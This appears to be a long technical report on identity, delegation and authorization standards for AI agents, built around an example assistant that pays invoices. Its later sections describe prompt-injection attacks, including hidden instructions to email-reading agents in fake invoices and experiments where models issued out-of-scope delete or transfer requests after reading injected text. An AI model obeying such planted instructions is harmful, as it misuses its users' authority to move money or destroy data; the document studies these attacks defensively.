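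A developer can easily implement impersonation by mistake. The `actor_token` is optional, and Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible without it. Their main worked example leaves it out, and the resulting token names only the user. A developer who copies that example gets a narrower, shorter-lived token, but the log problem remains. Even if the assistant sends both tokens, the server may name only the employee.

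Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scope and lifetime of delegated tokens, but they don't require the new token to allow less than the old one. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two, so if the company revokes the employee's original token, the payment token keeps working unless the company has built a way to cancel it too. A short lifetime limits this risk, and the token in the standard's main example lasts one minute.

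### Adding a sub-agent

Suppose the sub-agent that compares the invoice with the delivery note has its own SPIFFE ID and needs to read the note in the document store. The assistant gives it a token meant for the sub-agent, and the sub-agent exchanges that token for this one:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://documents.example.com",
  "exp": 1796461560,
  "sub": "employee-2291",
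  "scope": "delivery_notes.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/delivery-checker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, the sub-agent. The `act` nested inside it identifies the assistant, which acted earlier. If the sub-agent delegated again, the server would nest both inside a new outer `act`, so the earliest actor is always the innermost.

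A service that receives this token must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only". The document store can log that the request came through the assistant, but it may not refuse the request for that reason or give the sub-agent extra access because the assistant is trusted.

Jones and colleagues don't explain the rule, but it has a practical advantage. The authorization server decides what the sub-agent may do and puts the result in the top-level claims, so services don't have to interpret the history themselves. The disadvantage is that if the company discovers that the assistant is compromised, the document store must still ignore the assistant's name, even though it appears in the token. The company must make the authorization server refuse further exchanges and separately revoke the tokens already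 issued.

### Crossing into another organization

Marlow Paper might let customers look up their orders through an online service, which the assistant could use to check the invoice. Marlow's service accepts only tokens from Marlow's own authorization server, and that server has never dealt with the employee. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to get from one server to the other:

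1. The assistant finds the address of Marlow's authorization server, for example in the order service's published metadata.
2. It asks its own company's authorization server to exchange its current token for a grant addressed to Marlow's.
3. The company's server returns the grant, a signed JSON Web Token.
4. The assistant presents the grant to Marlow's authorization server.
5. Marlow's server checks the signature against the company's public key, works out which user the grant refers to, applies its own policy and issues an access token.
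6. The assistant uses that token to look up the order.

The two companies must agree to this beforehand because Marlow's server has to trust the company's key. The method therefore suits regular business partners better than an agent that finds a new service during a task.

Either server may add, change or remove claims. Sometimes it has to, because one company may know a user as `johndoe@a.example` and the other as `doe.john@b.example`. Removing claims also protects privacy. In one example, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but leaves out that the customer has a premium account. A server may also drop the `act` claim, in which case Marlow would learn about the employee but not the assistant. The draft doesn't define a format for translated claims, so the two sides have to agree on what each one means.

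Anyone who steals the grant may be able to exchange it for an access token. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest making the grant short-lived and single-use, and checking which client presents it. They also advise against Marlow's server issuing refresh tokens, because the assistant could use them to keep its access to Marlow's service after the employee had logged out or lost their permissions at their own company.

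Identity chaining is close to becoming a standard. In August 2026, the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication.

### Starting from an OpenID Connect login

Many companies already have the trust relationship that chaining requires, because their employees use one company account to log in to many outside applications. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, extend this arrangement from logging in to fetching data. Suppose the employee uses the company account for both the assistant and the outside file service that holds the invoices. After the employee logs in to the assistant, the process runs as follows:

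1. The assistant receives an ID token from the company's login server.
2. It sends the ID token back to the login server and asks for a grant addressed to the file service's authorization server.
3. The login server checks that it issued the ID token to this assistant. It then applies the administrator's policy on which applications may connect and what access they may have.
4. The assistant exchanges the grant for an access token at the file service's authorization server, which can still refuse or reduce the access.

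This follows the rule against using an ID token as an access token, because the ID token goes only to the client it was meant for and back to the server that issued it.

The file service doesn't have to show the employee an approval screen, because the administrator's policy takes its place. The company also gains control over a connection it might not have known about, since applications normally connect to each other without involving the login server. If the login server accepts a refresh token in place of the ID token, the assistant can get a new grant at midnight without the employee having to log in again.

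The grant can include `authorization_details`, so it could restrict the assistant to invoices from Marlow Paper. The login server may remove or change parts of the request, but it must include the permissions it approved in the grant.

The draft is weaker on delegation. Parecki and colleagues make the `act` claim optional and leave open how a server should handle an `actor_token`. The grant must name the client as well as the user, so the file service can tell that the assistant is calling for the employee, but there is no agreed way to add the sub-agent. In the draft's example, the grant lasts five minutes but the access token lasts 24 hours. If the company blocked the assistant at noon, the company's login server would refuse new grants, but the assistant might still be able to read invoices until the next day.

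### Transaction tokens inside one service

The payment service that the assistant calls may consist of several programs: one that receives requests, one that checks for fraud and one that moves the money. The program that moves the money also needs the identity of the person the payment is for. If the first program forwarded the assistant's access token to the others, each of them would hold a credential that the first program accepts.

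Transaction tokens avoid this. The first program obtains a short-lived internal token that describes the request, and the programs behind it pass this token along. An Internet-Draft extends the idea to agents. According to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), the draft's tokens carry the identities of the user and the actor, along with details about the agent, through a series of calls, but don't keep a running total of what the agents have spent.

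Prakash (2026), who designed a competing protocol, adds in *AIP* that these tokens don't work between organizations and give each program the same authority as the one before it. Neither limit matters much in the payment example, because the programs belong to one organization and handle one request. They mostly need to keep the employee's and assistant's names attached.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

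With token exchange, the assistant must contact the authorization server each time it needs a narrower token for a sub-agent. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the assistant narrow a token without contacting the server. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction, called a caveat, but nobody can remove one.

The format relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The company's server creates the first code, and each caveat uses the previous code as its key:

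```text
code0 = HMAC(server's secret, "token 81")
code1 = HMAC(code0, "payee is Marlow Paper")
code2 = HMAC(code1, "amount is at most 420 EUR")
```

Suppose the assistant holds `code1` and adds the amount limit. It gives the sub-agent the text of both caveats and `code2`, but not `code1`. The sub-agent can add a third caveat in the same way. It can't remove the amount limit, because it would need `code1`, which it can't calculate. The payment service recomputes the whole series from the server's secret and checks that the last code matches.

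The payment service therefore needs the server's secret, which it could also use to forge any macaroon. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify a token without being able to create one.

In March 2026, Prakash built the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) on Biscuit. An AIP token starts with a block that sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. An agent that delegates adds a signed block with narrower limits and a reason for the delegation. In one example, a coordinating agent starts with $5 and access to every tool. It gives a research agent 50 cents and two tools, search and browse. The research agent then gives a temporary agent 10 cents and search alone. The temporary agent can finish by adding a report of the result and its cost, but AIP doesn't require anyone to check that the report is true.

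Prakash measured how much time and space this takes:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a simple token with no delegations | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Checking a token after five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Extra size per delegation | 340 to 380 bytes |
| Time added to a tool call on one machine | About 0.2 ms |
| Time added to a two-agent task with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms |

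These figures show that the cryptography takes little time. Prakash didn't test token exchange, leaving that for future work, so whether AIP is faster remains unknown. Speed may not be a strong argument for AIP anyway, because the two model calls took almost all of the 2.7 seconds. A request to a nearby authorization server would probably also add too little delay to notice.

In security tests, AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts (six attacks, each repeated 100 times), while ordinary signed tokens rejected 400. The two attacks that ordinary tokens missed were delegating too many times and leaving out the reason for a delegation, both of which break rules that AIP introduced. An authorization server could enforce similar rules if they were added to it.

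The budget is also weaker than it sounds because it limits each token separately, and AIP leaves the total to the software that runs the agents. An assistant with a 420-euro budget could therefore give two sub-agents 420 euros each, and both tokens would be valid. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* makes the general point that narrowing a token offline can't establish sole ownership of a sum of money, which requires a shared record.

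The main disadvantage of working without a server is that tokens are hard to revoke. If the company cuts off the assistant, a sub-agent may still hold a token the company never knew about. AIP handles this by using tokens that last less than an hour. South suggests capping how many times an agent can use a credential, which limits the damage even when revocation is late, but someone then has to count the uses.

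Two later designs address revocation. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a token is valid only if no link in its chain has been revoked, and the verifier must not rely on an earlier check. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, which lets a company revoke one delegation without cutting off an agent that other people also use, as long as another valid route leads to the agent. Both designs need current revocation information, so they give up some of the independence that made offline tokens attractive.

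For the Marlow payment, token exchange is the better choice. The company already runs an authorization server, which can apply the latest policy and stop issuing tokens as soon as something goes wrong. Holder-narrowed tokens make more sense when agents from several organizations work together and no single server can issue tokens for them all.

### Does token exchange keep a record of the chain?

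In arguing against OAuth, Prakash claims that token exchange produces a new token with "no record of the original authorization chain". This misdescribes the standard. Jones and colleagues defined nested `act` claims to record that chain, and call them a history trail. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a review of agent identity and authorization, also describes token exchange as recording the chain.

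A weaker version of the claim is true. The record is optional, so a particular server may not keep one. Even when it does, only the latest server signs the token. A service that sees the sub-agent and the assistant in an `act` claim therefore has to trust that this server copied the earlier entries faithfully. *OAuth Actor Receipts* explains this problem and proposes separately signed evidence for each earlier step. In AIP, every delegating agent signs its own block, so a later party can't change earlier blocks without detection. South considers this kind of proof, back to the original user, essential for long chains.

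The difference matters little inside one company, where the same server usually issues every token in the chain, but much more when a request passes through several companies and one of them might hide its part in a mistake.

OAuth also lacks common rules for handling the record. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard doesn't specify how servers should preserve, extend or check a chain over several exchanges. They propose six variants, some of which disclose only part of the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to show actors in cross-company grants, access tokens and transaction tokens, so the chain could be intact in one token and missing from the next. Both are individual proposals without the standing of the identity chaining draft.

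### Making each delegation narrower

A complete record of the chain doesn't limit what the agents in it can do. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, accepts that nested `act` claims record delegation, but objects that nothing in token exchange makes each step narrower or takes account of what an agent has already done. Muruaga proposes a gateway that does both. It sits between the agents and their tools, holds a signed description of the session's permissions, and calculates each sub-agent's share:

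```text
resources = parent's resources ∩ resources for the sub-agent's role
actions   = parent's actions ∩ actions for the sub-agent's role
data      = parent's data classes ∩ data classes for the role
forbidden = parent's forbidden combinations ∪ those for the role
```

Suppose the invoice assistant may read invoices, read delivery notes and start payments. Its sub-agent, the delivery checker, has a role that allows it to read delivery notes and send messages. The delivery checker may only read delivery notes, because that is the only permission on both lists. Any combination of actions forbidden to the assistant is also forbidden to the delivery checker.

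The gateway also tracks a budget, which includes how much irreversible damage a session may do. What the agents above a sub-agent have already used counts against its budget. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, the set of resources an attacker could affect through a compromised agent never grows from one delegation to the next, though it may stay the same size if the roles are too broad. The proof assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway.

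The forbidden combinations set limits that an ordinary token can't express. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to send email, but doing both in one session could leak the documents. The gateway records when the agent reads a confidential document and then blocks it from sending anything outside the company.

To test this without depending on whether a model falls for a trick, Muruaga assumed that it always does. The test program inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. These were the shares of attacks that succeeded:

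| Type of attack | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to an outsider | 75 to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway also made agents less useful. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve actions that needed approval.

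The zero in the first row depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9 percent of those attempts succeeded. In InjecAgent's other 510 cases, the attacker needed only one harmful action, and 60.4 percent of these attacks got through even with the full list because the action was permitted.

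There is less evidence on delegation itself. The gateway made the expected decision in all 99 test chains of two to eight steps, but Muruaga wrote those tests. In another test, the gateway stopped a third transfer when the budget allowed two. An attacker could still read a document in one session and send it in another, because when a session ends, the gateway discards the history it uses to detect forbidden combinations of actions.

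The forged invoice would probably get through as well. To pay Marlow, the assistant has to read an invoice and then send money, so the company must allow that combination for this task. The gateway doesn't check the details of a permitted call, such as whose account number it contains.

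## Where the standards converge: agents as workloads (2025 to 2026)

A company that wants its assistant to pay Marlow Paper can take a SPIFFE name, an OAuth client, a delegated token and a revocation signal from separate documents, but it must still work out how they fit together. In 2026 there were two efforts to combine them. NIST planned a laboratory demonstration with commercial products, and a group of engineers from identity, cloud and security companies wrote a design that covers the path from the agent's name to its audit log. Both treat an agent as software that existing identity standards can largely cover.

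### The NIST project

NIST published its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, as an initial public draft on February 5, 2026 and took comments until April 2. The paper sets no requirements. The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from products on the market and publishes practice guides explaining how it built them. The center plans to produce one for agents.

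Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside companies and agencies, where someone controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The possible use cases are office work, security analysis and software development. They postpone work on external agents from untrusted sources. They also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, which is a little odd, because one of their questions is how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent assembles from several sources. Tom's assistant has this problem with the salary review.

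Six standards are under consideration:

| Standard | Possible job in the project |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connect agents to tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1, with extensions | Grant and limit access |
| OpenID Connect | Carry information about the user's login and consent |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Identify and authenticate the agent's workload |
| System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) | Create, update and remove agents' identities across systems |
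| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) | Express policy as a graph of users, objects and attributes, and update it when something happens |

NIST's guidelines on zero trust, digital identity and token protection would also apply. The token guidelines were still a draft in February, and NIST (2026) announced the final version on September 15.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The demonstration was still a plan at that point.

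NIST described the main themes of the comments in its August blog post but did not say how many respondents held each view. It reported that companies and identity vendors agree on treating agents as entities with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. NIST considers OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE a sound starting point for use inside a company.

Two other settings are more difficult. A shop or bank that serves the public has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and it may mistake the agent for the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at authenticators for agents that are bound to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. The other setting is a developer's own laptop. An agent running there under the developer's account can do whatever the developer can, and the company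 may have no central record that it exists. NIST suggests a sandbox or another hardened environment for such agents.

Some respondents wanted the project to plan for failure. In its comments, the digital identity company SpruceID compared prompt injection to attempts to fool a face scanner with a fake face. Designers of biometric systems expect such attempts and use several layers of protection. SpruceID wants the same for agents, including limits on what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

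In its August post, NIST promised a follow-up on the principles behind durable agent design. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) followed on October 27. It is a blog post, the second in a series, so it has less standing than a NIST guideline. Its title uses the same term as the main design at the IETF.

### How AIMS came about

The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is the design in Kasselman and colleagues' Internet-Draft, the source of the six-step agent loop. In January 2026, *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman and Lombardo, 2026) combined OAuth with WIMSE, the IETF's work on workload identity, for agents that call one another. The first version of the broader AIMS draft followed in March, written by four engineers from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity. They sent it to the OAuth group as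 well as the WIMSE group because a large part of it relied on OAuth work (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). By July, engineers from OpenAI and Okta had joined as authors.

The WIMSE group then adopted the draft. The IETF's record, last updated on September 9, lists the July text by Kasselman and colleagues as replaced by a working group document, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document. It is still an Internet-Draft, and the group can change any part of it. The July text's intended status was "Informational", so it would not have become an internet standard even if published as an RFC.

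### AIMS layer by layer

AIMS is a conceptual model that introduces no new protocol, and a company can implement it in one product or across many. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so a payment service can't determine what the assistant may do until it has identified the software making the call.

| Layer, from the bottom | What it does for the invoice assistant | What fills it |
|---|---|---|
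| Identifier | Names the assistant | A WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE ID |
| Credentials | Let the assistant prove the name | WIMSE certificates and tokens, or SVIDs |
| Provisioning | Checks the assistant and its surroundings, then issues and renews credentials | SPIFFE, as one example |
| Authentication | Proves the name to the payment service | Mutual TLS, WIMSE proof tokens or HTTP Message Signatures |
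| Authorization | Establishes what the assistant may do, and for whom | OAuth 2.0 and several extensions |
| Monitoring, observability and remediation | Records what happened and reduces access when something goes wrong | OpenID Shared Signals, plus audit logs |
| Policy | Holds the company's own rules for all of the above | No standard |
| Compliance | Compares the assistant's behavior with those rules | No standard |

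Every agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier. Kasselman and colleagues want it to stay the same for as long as the workload identity exists, because permissions, delegation and audit records all refer to it. The rule is clear for one assistant in one process, but it does not settle how to count copies and sub-agents, which the OAuth and WIMSE groups were still discussing in November.

**Credentials.** The agent must be able to prove cryptographically that the identifier is its own, and every credential must have an expiry time. Short lifetimes and secure hardware for the private key are recommended but not required. The JWT-SVID is an accepted format, but it fits this layer poorly because, as a bearer token, it doesn't prove that the sender controls the identifier.

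A note in the draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" because they don't identify anyone, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The draft is often read as banning them; it doesn't do so explicitly, but its other rules in effect exclude them. A key with no expiry and no link to an identifier can't serve as an agent's main credential, and an agent may not use a static client secret to authenticate to an OAuth server. If an older service can't accept the main credential, the agent can exchange it for one made for that service.

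By contrast, the rule against exposing credentials to the model is absolute, and it also covers the credentials that tools need. A developer who pastes a database password into the assistant's standing instructions breaks this rule, even if the assistant uses an SVID everywhere else.

**Provisioning.** Before it issues or renews an agent's credential, the system carries out what Kasselman and colleagues call a posture assessment. It might examine the software's origin, its configuration, where it is running or evidence from secure hardware. A doubtful result might lead the system to refuse the credential or, for example, to shorten its lifetime. One fact may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a riskier one may need several independent facts. The draft prescribes no particular check, so two companies can both follow it and mean very different things by a "verified" agent.

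**Authentication.** The assistant can use mutual TLS or, where a proxy ends the connection, sign its requests with either a WIMSE proof token, which works like the signed proof that accompanies a WIT-SVID, or HTTP Message Signatures. HTTP Message Signatures suit the Marlow payment better because they also cover the request body, which contains the amount and account number. With either signing method, the payment service has to limit each message's lifetime and reject repeats.

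**Authorization** is by far the longest part of the draft, and nearly all of it is OAuth. The payment service must consider both the assistant's and the employee's identifiers in the access token. Token exchange and identity chaining let the assistant access further services.

AIMS also has to handle approvals in the middle of a task. Suppose the authorization server decides that a payment needs the employee's confirmation. The assistant can use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID protocol that sends a request to the employee's phone, outside the assistant's window. The employee can then approve or refuse without giving the assistant a password. But the client must always start a CIBA request, and Kasselman and colleagues concede that the protocol fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises partway through the work. They expect that more specification will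 be needed.

**Monitoring, observability and remediation.** The upper layers depend on evidence from the lower ones. Kasselman and colleagues want operators to be able to reconstruct a task across every service it touched, and recommend that monitoring systems compare events from agents, tools and models. A copied token might seem normal in events from the document store or the payment service alone, but suspicious when the combined events show it was used from different countries.

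The policy and compliance layers have no standard, and AIMS advises against writing one as part of this work, reasonably enough, because rules depend on a company's risks, industry and legal duties. A company can keep its policy in any format, as long as people can review it and tell versions apart. Compliance then means comparing logs with that policy. With AIMS, the payment service can reliably establish that the invoice assistant is calling for someone in accounts, but whoever writes the company's rules decides whether such a caller may send 4,200 euros. NIST's candidates could help. NGAC is a way of writing such rules, and AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification that NIST mentions in August, gives enforcement points a common way to ask a policy engine for a decision.

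### One payment through the whole design

Put together, the layers would handle the Marlow payment roughly like this:

1. The platform starts the assistant, checks it and gives it a certificate for `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-assistant`.
2. The employee logs in at the company's authorization server, preferably with a passkey, a login key that a fake website can't collect. The employee then approves the assistant's request for access.
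3. The assistant receives an authorization code. It authenticates to the same server with its certificate and exchanges the code for a short-lived access token.
4. The assistant's program calls the payment service with the token. The model has chosen the call but has never had access to the certificate's private key or the token.
5. The payment service checks the token, the two identifiers in it and its own policy.
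6. The payment service exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which its internal programs pass to one another. The transaction token contains the amount.
7. Each party logs its part. If the company later ends the assistant's session, a signal tells the payment service to stop accepting the token.

The exchange in step 6 keeps the access token out of the internal programs' logs and crash reports. Someone who found a transaction token there couldn't use it to start another payment or change the amount.

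However, this protection starts only after the assistant has called the payment service, when the amount enters the transaction token. If the assistant misread the scan and asked for 4,200 euros, the token protects that incorrect amount.

### The missing 420 euros

Rich Authorization Requests would put the amount in the grant at step 2, before the assistant makes the call. The July version of AIMS never names that standard. It comes closest in a sentence on privacy, where Kasselman and colleagues advise agents to request only the minimum "scopes and authorization details" for a task. A company could meet all of the draft's mandatory requirements and still give its assistant a token with the scope `payments` and no amount.

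NIST takes a different line. Its August post presents Rich Authorization Requests as the response to broad, fixed scopes, alongside transaction tokens.

The gap in AIMS is easy to fill, since Rich Authorization Requests work with the same OAuth flows. It may be deliberate, because Kasselman and colleagues' specification does not cover how to turn a task in ordinary language into a list of required permissions, and without that step there is no amount to put in the request. But for an assistant that pays bills, leaving out Rich Authorization Requests is a serious weakness, and a reader who used the draft as a checklist would not notice the omission.

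### One trust setup for a whole platform

AIMS assumes that the authorization server can recognize the agent. This is simple inside one company, but an outside service may face thousands of agents on a hosting platform, some of which exist for only an hour, and no administrator can register each one.

The Workload Authorization Grant is a proposal for this case. In the version of November 2, 2026, Carleton and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the outside service trusts the platform once. Suppose the invoice assistant runs on such a platform and needs the price list that Marlow Paper offers to business customers:

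1. An administrator at Marlow configures its authorization server to trust the platform's identity provider. This happens once for the whole platform.
2. The platform gives the assistant an opaque identifier, a string that reveals nothing about the assistant. The platform never reassigns it to another workload.
3. The platform signs a grant that names this one assistant.
4. The assistant presents the grant to Marlow's authorization server. The server may not have encountered the assistant before, but it doesn't reject it for that reason.
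5. Marlow's own policy determines what access the assistant gets. The policy can use further facts that the platform asserts about the assistant.

The grant is a JSON Web Token. With invented details, its main fields could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://identity.agent-platform.example",
  "sub": "wl_7f3c91d0a24e",
  "aud": "https://login.marlow.example",
  "exp": 1796461500
}
```

The rule against reassignment prevents a new agent from inheriting an old agent's access. If Marlow gave extra access to `wl_7f3c91d0a24e` and the platform later used the same string for a stranger's agent, the stranger would get that access too. A readable name such as `invoice-assistant` is more likely to be reused this way.

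This is convenient, but Marlow's server relies on the platform to identify every agent the platform hosts, so an intruder who could sign with the platform's key could pose as any of them. The server's default policy is also very important, because the rule is that a server doesn't turn away unfamiliar agents. It would be reasonable to let an agent that nobody at Marlow has heard of see public prices, but not customer records.

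The grant covers agents that act on their own behalf, and acting for a user is out of scope. An agent could use the grant to fetch a price list, but not to show that an employee had asked for a payment. Carleton and colleagues intend it to work with delegation methods such as token exchange, where the agent would appear as the actor, but they leave that combination to other documents.

The draft has one editor, from Anthropic, and co-authors from OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity. It is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, and it is not an industry agreement. The text calls itself early and exploratory, and states that it describes neither a finished product nor the position of its contributors' employers. It also leaves open whether the method needs a document of its own.

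### Points of agreement

Similar advice comes from outside the IETF. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper from March, calls for a unique, short-lived identity for each agent. Kalyanasundaram (2026), in a position paper for an April workshop, argues that agents should be full principals with their own identity and permissions. Between these documents, NIST's posts and AIMS, there is broad agreement on five points:

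- An agent needs an identity of its own and should not borrow its user's login.
- Its credentials should be short-lived and issued while it runs, in place of a fixed key in a settings file.
- When it acts for someone, the record should name both the agent and that person.
- Its access should be narrow and valid only at the intended service.
- New work should build on OAuth and workload identity wherever these already do the job.

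The agreement is real but not fully independent, because several of the documents share authors. AIMS has six authors, three of whom, Steele, Parecki and Campbell, also wrote the Workload Authorization Grant. Parecki and Campbell helped write the draft that extends company logins to data access, and Kasselman helped write the ones on identity chaining and SPIFFE client authentication. A small group of OAuth experts has concluded that OAuth is the right foundation, and they may well be right. The 600 responses to NIST are a better test because they came from across the industry, but NIST has not published how many respondents objected.

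Some accounts also credit identity with too much. Kalyanasundaram cites a 2025 demonstration in which a malicious GitHub issue, a public comment on a software project, hijacked an AI assistant and made it leak data from its user's private repositories. Kalyanasundaram blames the lack of an identity and permission boundary around the agent. The argument about permissions is convincing, because an assistant limited to the public project would have had no private data to leak, but a separate identity alone would only have changed the name in the log.

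### The case for a new protocol

The best-known dissenter is Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. His proposal, AAuth, is a new protocol rather than another extension. It addresses a mismatch between OAuth, which expects a client to register with a server before using it, and agents, which constantly call services for the first time. In AAuth, an agent has its own key and signs every request with HTTP Message Signatures, so it needs neither a client secret nor a bearer token. A service can check the signature on first contact, then decide whether it also needs a user's approval.

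A separate proposal, also called AAuth, takes the opposite approach. This draft, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, extends OAuth to agents that people reach by telephone or text message. A phone call has no browser to redirect, so the usual OAuth flow doesn't work. Instead, the agent collects identifying details in conversation and uses them to request a token. A model that mishears or invents a detail could gain access to another person's account, a risk that ordinary OAuth doesn't have. Preventing this is one of the draft's main concerns.

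Advocates of decentralized identifiers object to relying on an issuing organization. A decentralized identifier is a name that holders can prove they control with a cryptographic key, without a login from a particular provider. The World Wide Web Consortium standardized the format in 2022. An agent could keep the same name across platforms and collect signed statements about itself.

Hushmesh, a company that works on cryptographic identifiers, argues in a comment on NIST's August post that an agent inherits all the weaknesses of the organization that runs it, including those in its staff, servers and key management. Any service that accepts the agent accepts those weaknesses too, and they add up as agents from several organizations work together. The company concludes that this requires a new foundation. It has an interest in that conclusion, but its description of the problem is accurate,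 and the Workload Authorization Grant illustrates it well. A decentralized identifier would not remove the problem, because it shows only that the same key holder is back. Marlow Paper would still need someone it trusts to confirm that the key belongs to its customer's assistant.

In their April 2026 paper, Otsuka and colleagues criticize the assumptions behind identity systems. Systems built for people can assume that a name belongs to one individual who stays broadly the same. An agent with many copies and a replaceable model breaks both assumptions, which directly challenges AIMS's reliance on a stable identifier. A posture assessment could include the model version, with credentials refused after an unapproved change. That would answer part of the criticism, but the draft doesn't require it.

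The documents in this debate differ a good deal in standing:

| Document | Approach | Formal status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper | Apply existing standards | Initial public draft, with no requirements |
| NIST design tenets | Principles for agent identity systems | Blog post |
| AIMS | Combine existing standards | Internet-Draft adopted by the WIMSE group |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Extend OAuth | Individual Internet-Draft |
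| AAuth (Hardt) | New protocol | Individual proposal |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Extend OAuth | Individual Internet-Draft |
| Decentralized identifiers | New basis for names | W3C standard, not specific to agents |
| Otsuka and colleagues | Start again from first principles | Research paper |

For the invoice assistant, extending the existing standards is clearly the better choice. The company controls the agent, the login server and the payment service, and it would gain little from a protocol that none of its software supports. The dissenters' argument is stronger for agents that connect to unfamiliar services, a problem NIST has put off. OAuth has been catching up there too, with client ID metadata documents and the working group's September discussion of HTTP Message Signatures, the method at the center of Hardt's design. If that continues, the two sides may end up sending similar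 messages and disagreeing mainly about the protocol's name.

Another commenter on NIST's post rejects the whole approach, arguing that permissions control an agent's reach "but not what the agent does with the permission". This objection applies equally to Hardt's protocol. A signed AAuth request to pay the thief's account would still prove that the right agent sent it.

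## When the token is valid and the model is misled

Criminals have started writing fake invoices for AI agents as well as for people. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails asked for about $88,000 and typically went to financial controllers. They looked like ordinary invoice fraud to a person, but they also contained instructions for email-reading agents, in tiny white text and in characters that screens don't normally display.

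If the invoice assistant obeyed such an instruction and sent Marlow Paper's 420 euros to a thief, every check on its access token could still succeed. The signature would show that the company's authorization server issued the token. The audience would be the payment service, and the token would not have expired. It would correctly name the employee and the assistant, and the assistant could prove that it holds the right key. These checks cover only the token and its holder, while the hidden instruction affects only which request the model selects.

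Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, because the assistant is authorized to read the invoice but not to follow instructions in it. In their analysis, an attack's severity depends on what the agent is allowed to do at that moment, not on how sophisticated the injected text is. If so, narrower permissions should reduce the damage even when the model is fooled.

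### One request, four authorization checks

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tests this by separating two events that most experiments combine. The model may select a request outside the task's permissions, and the service may then execute it:

```text
compromise = 1 if the request is outside the task's permissions, otherwise 0
harm       = compromise × (1 if the service executes the request, otherwise 0)
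```

Authorization can reduce harm, but it doesn't make the model any harder to fool.

Comparing authorization checks is difficult because a model's output varies. Given the same task twice, it may try to delete a file the first time and only read it the second, so one check may look better because it happened to face an easier request. Hagverdiyev avoids this with a method called paired replay:

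1. The model receives the user's task and a list of tools, and selects a call that fetches some content.
2. The content comes back with a malicious instruction in it.
3. The model selects its next request. The test program freezes the action, the resource and the arguments.
4. The program submits this identical request under four authorization conditions, resetting the service before each one.
5. Wherever the service refuses the request, the model gets one more turn.

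| Condition | Limits actions and resources? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bearer token | No | Nothing |
| Scoped token | Yes | Nothing |
| Key-bound token | Yes | A DPoP proof that the sender holds the private key |
| External policy engine | Yes | A separate program, Open Policy Agent, makes the decision |

The 128 scenarios involve files, calendars, email and payments. The attacker tries to destroy data, disclose it, cause an outside effect or gain more access. Five small open models ran each scenario ten times. In one scenario, the user wanted a summary of `report.txt`, and the retrieved text contained an instruction to delete the file. Gemma 3 4B sent a delete request. The service deleted the file under the broad-token condition but refused the same request under the other three conditions.

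| Model | Valid decisions after reading the attack | Outside the task's permissions | Executed with the broad token | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 36.7% |
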